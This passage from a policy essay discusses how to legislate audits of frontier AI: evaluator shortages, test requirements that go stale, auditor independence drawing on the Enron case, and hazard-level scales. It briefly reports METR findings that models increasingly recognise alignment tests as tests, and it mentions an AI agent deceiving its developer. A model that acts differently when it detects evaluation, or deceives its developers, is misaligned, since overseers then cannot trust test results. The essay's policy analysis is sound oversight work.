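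The shortage is a good reason to start with the few largest developers and phase the duty in, but a weaker reason to have no duty, because people train for a profession when there is work in it. Governments could also lend staff. Senator Maria Cantwell wants federal agencies to lead the testing, with the national laboratories and specialists in cyber, biological and nuclear security (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). These specialists would be most useful for questions about weapons, but few of them have studied whether an AI agent might deceive its developer.

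A law that names a test may force companies to keep using it after it has stopped being useful. If a legislature had adopted METR's newly revised tasks in January 2026, the required measurements would have been unreliable for the best models by May. A METR team also used AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found in November that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a scenario looked fake or contained an obvious temptation. A legal pass mark on alignment tests would therefore partly reward models for recognising them.

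Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about verification and that much better published evidence is more urgent. But she expects the industry will eventually need shared technical standards, enforced on every company and across borders.

A law can follow the same order. It can require access, the preservation of records and the publication of evidence now, and set pass marks once there are tests good enough to justify them. Some proposals would move faster. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, modelled on those used for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Each level would have its own safeguards, enforced by independent examiners inside the companies. The examiners could start work before the scale was ready, but six months looks very short for deciding where a model belongs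 on a scale of loss-of-control risk, given how immature the tests are.

A compulsory audit can be worse than none if companies choose a lenient auditor and then advertise the result. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, Enron paid the firm $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work.

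Congress responded in 2002 by giving an independent board committee the power to hire the auditor, banning auditors from selling clients many other services, and creating a public body to inspect auditors. The White House accord includes a similar board committee but neither of the other two protections. The EU code also leaves developers to appoint their own evaluators, who must meet requirements on independence and skill.

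Publishing evidence would help, though least where developers have redacted the most. Cotra argues that it would let scientists see which evaluators had done a poor or overly friendly job. Having a public authority pick the evaluator avoids the conflict more directly, and the European Commission can already do this when it orders an evaluation under Article 92.
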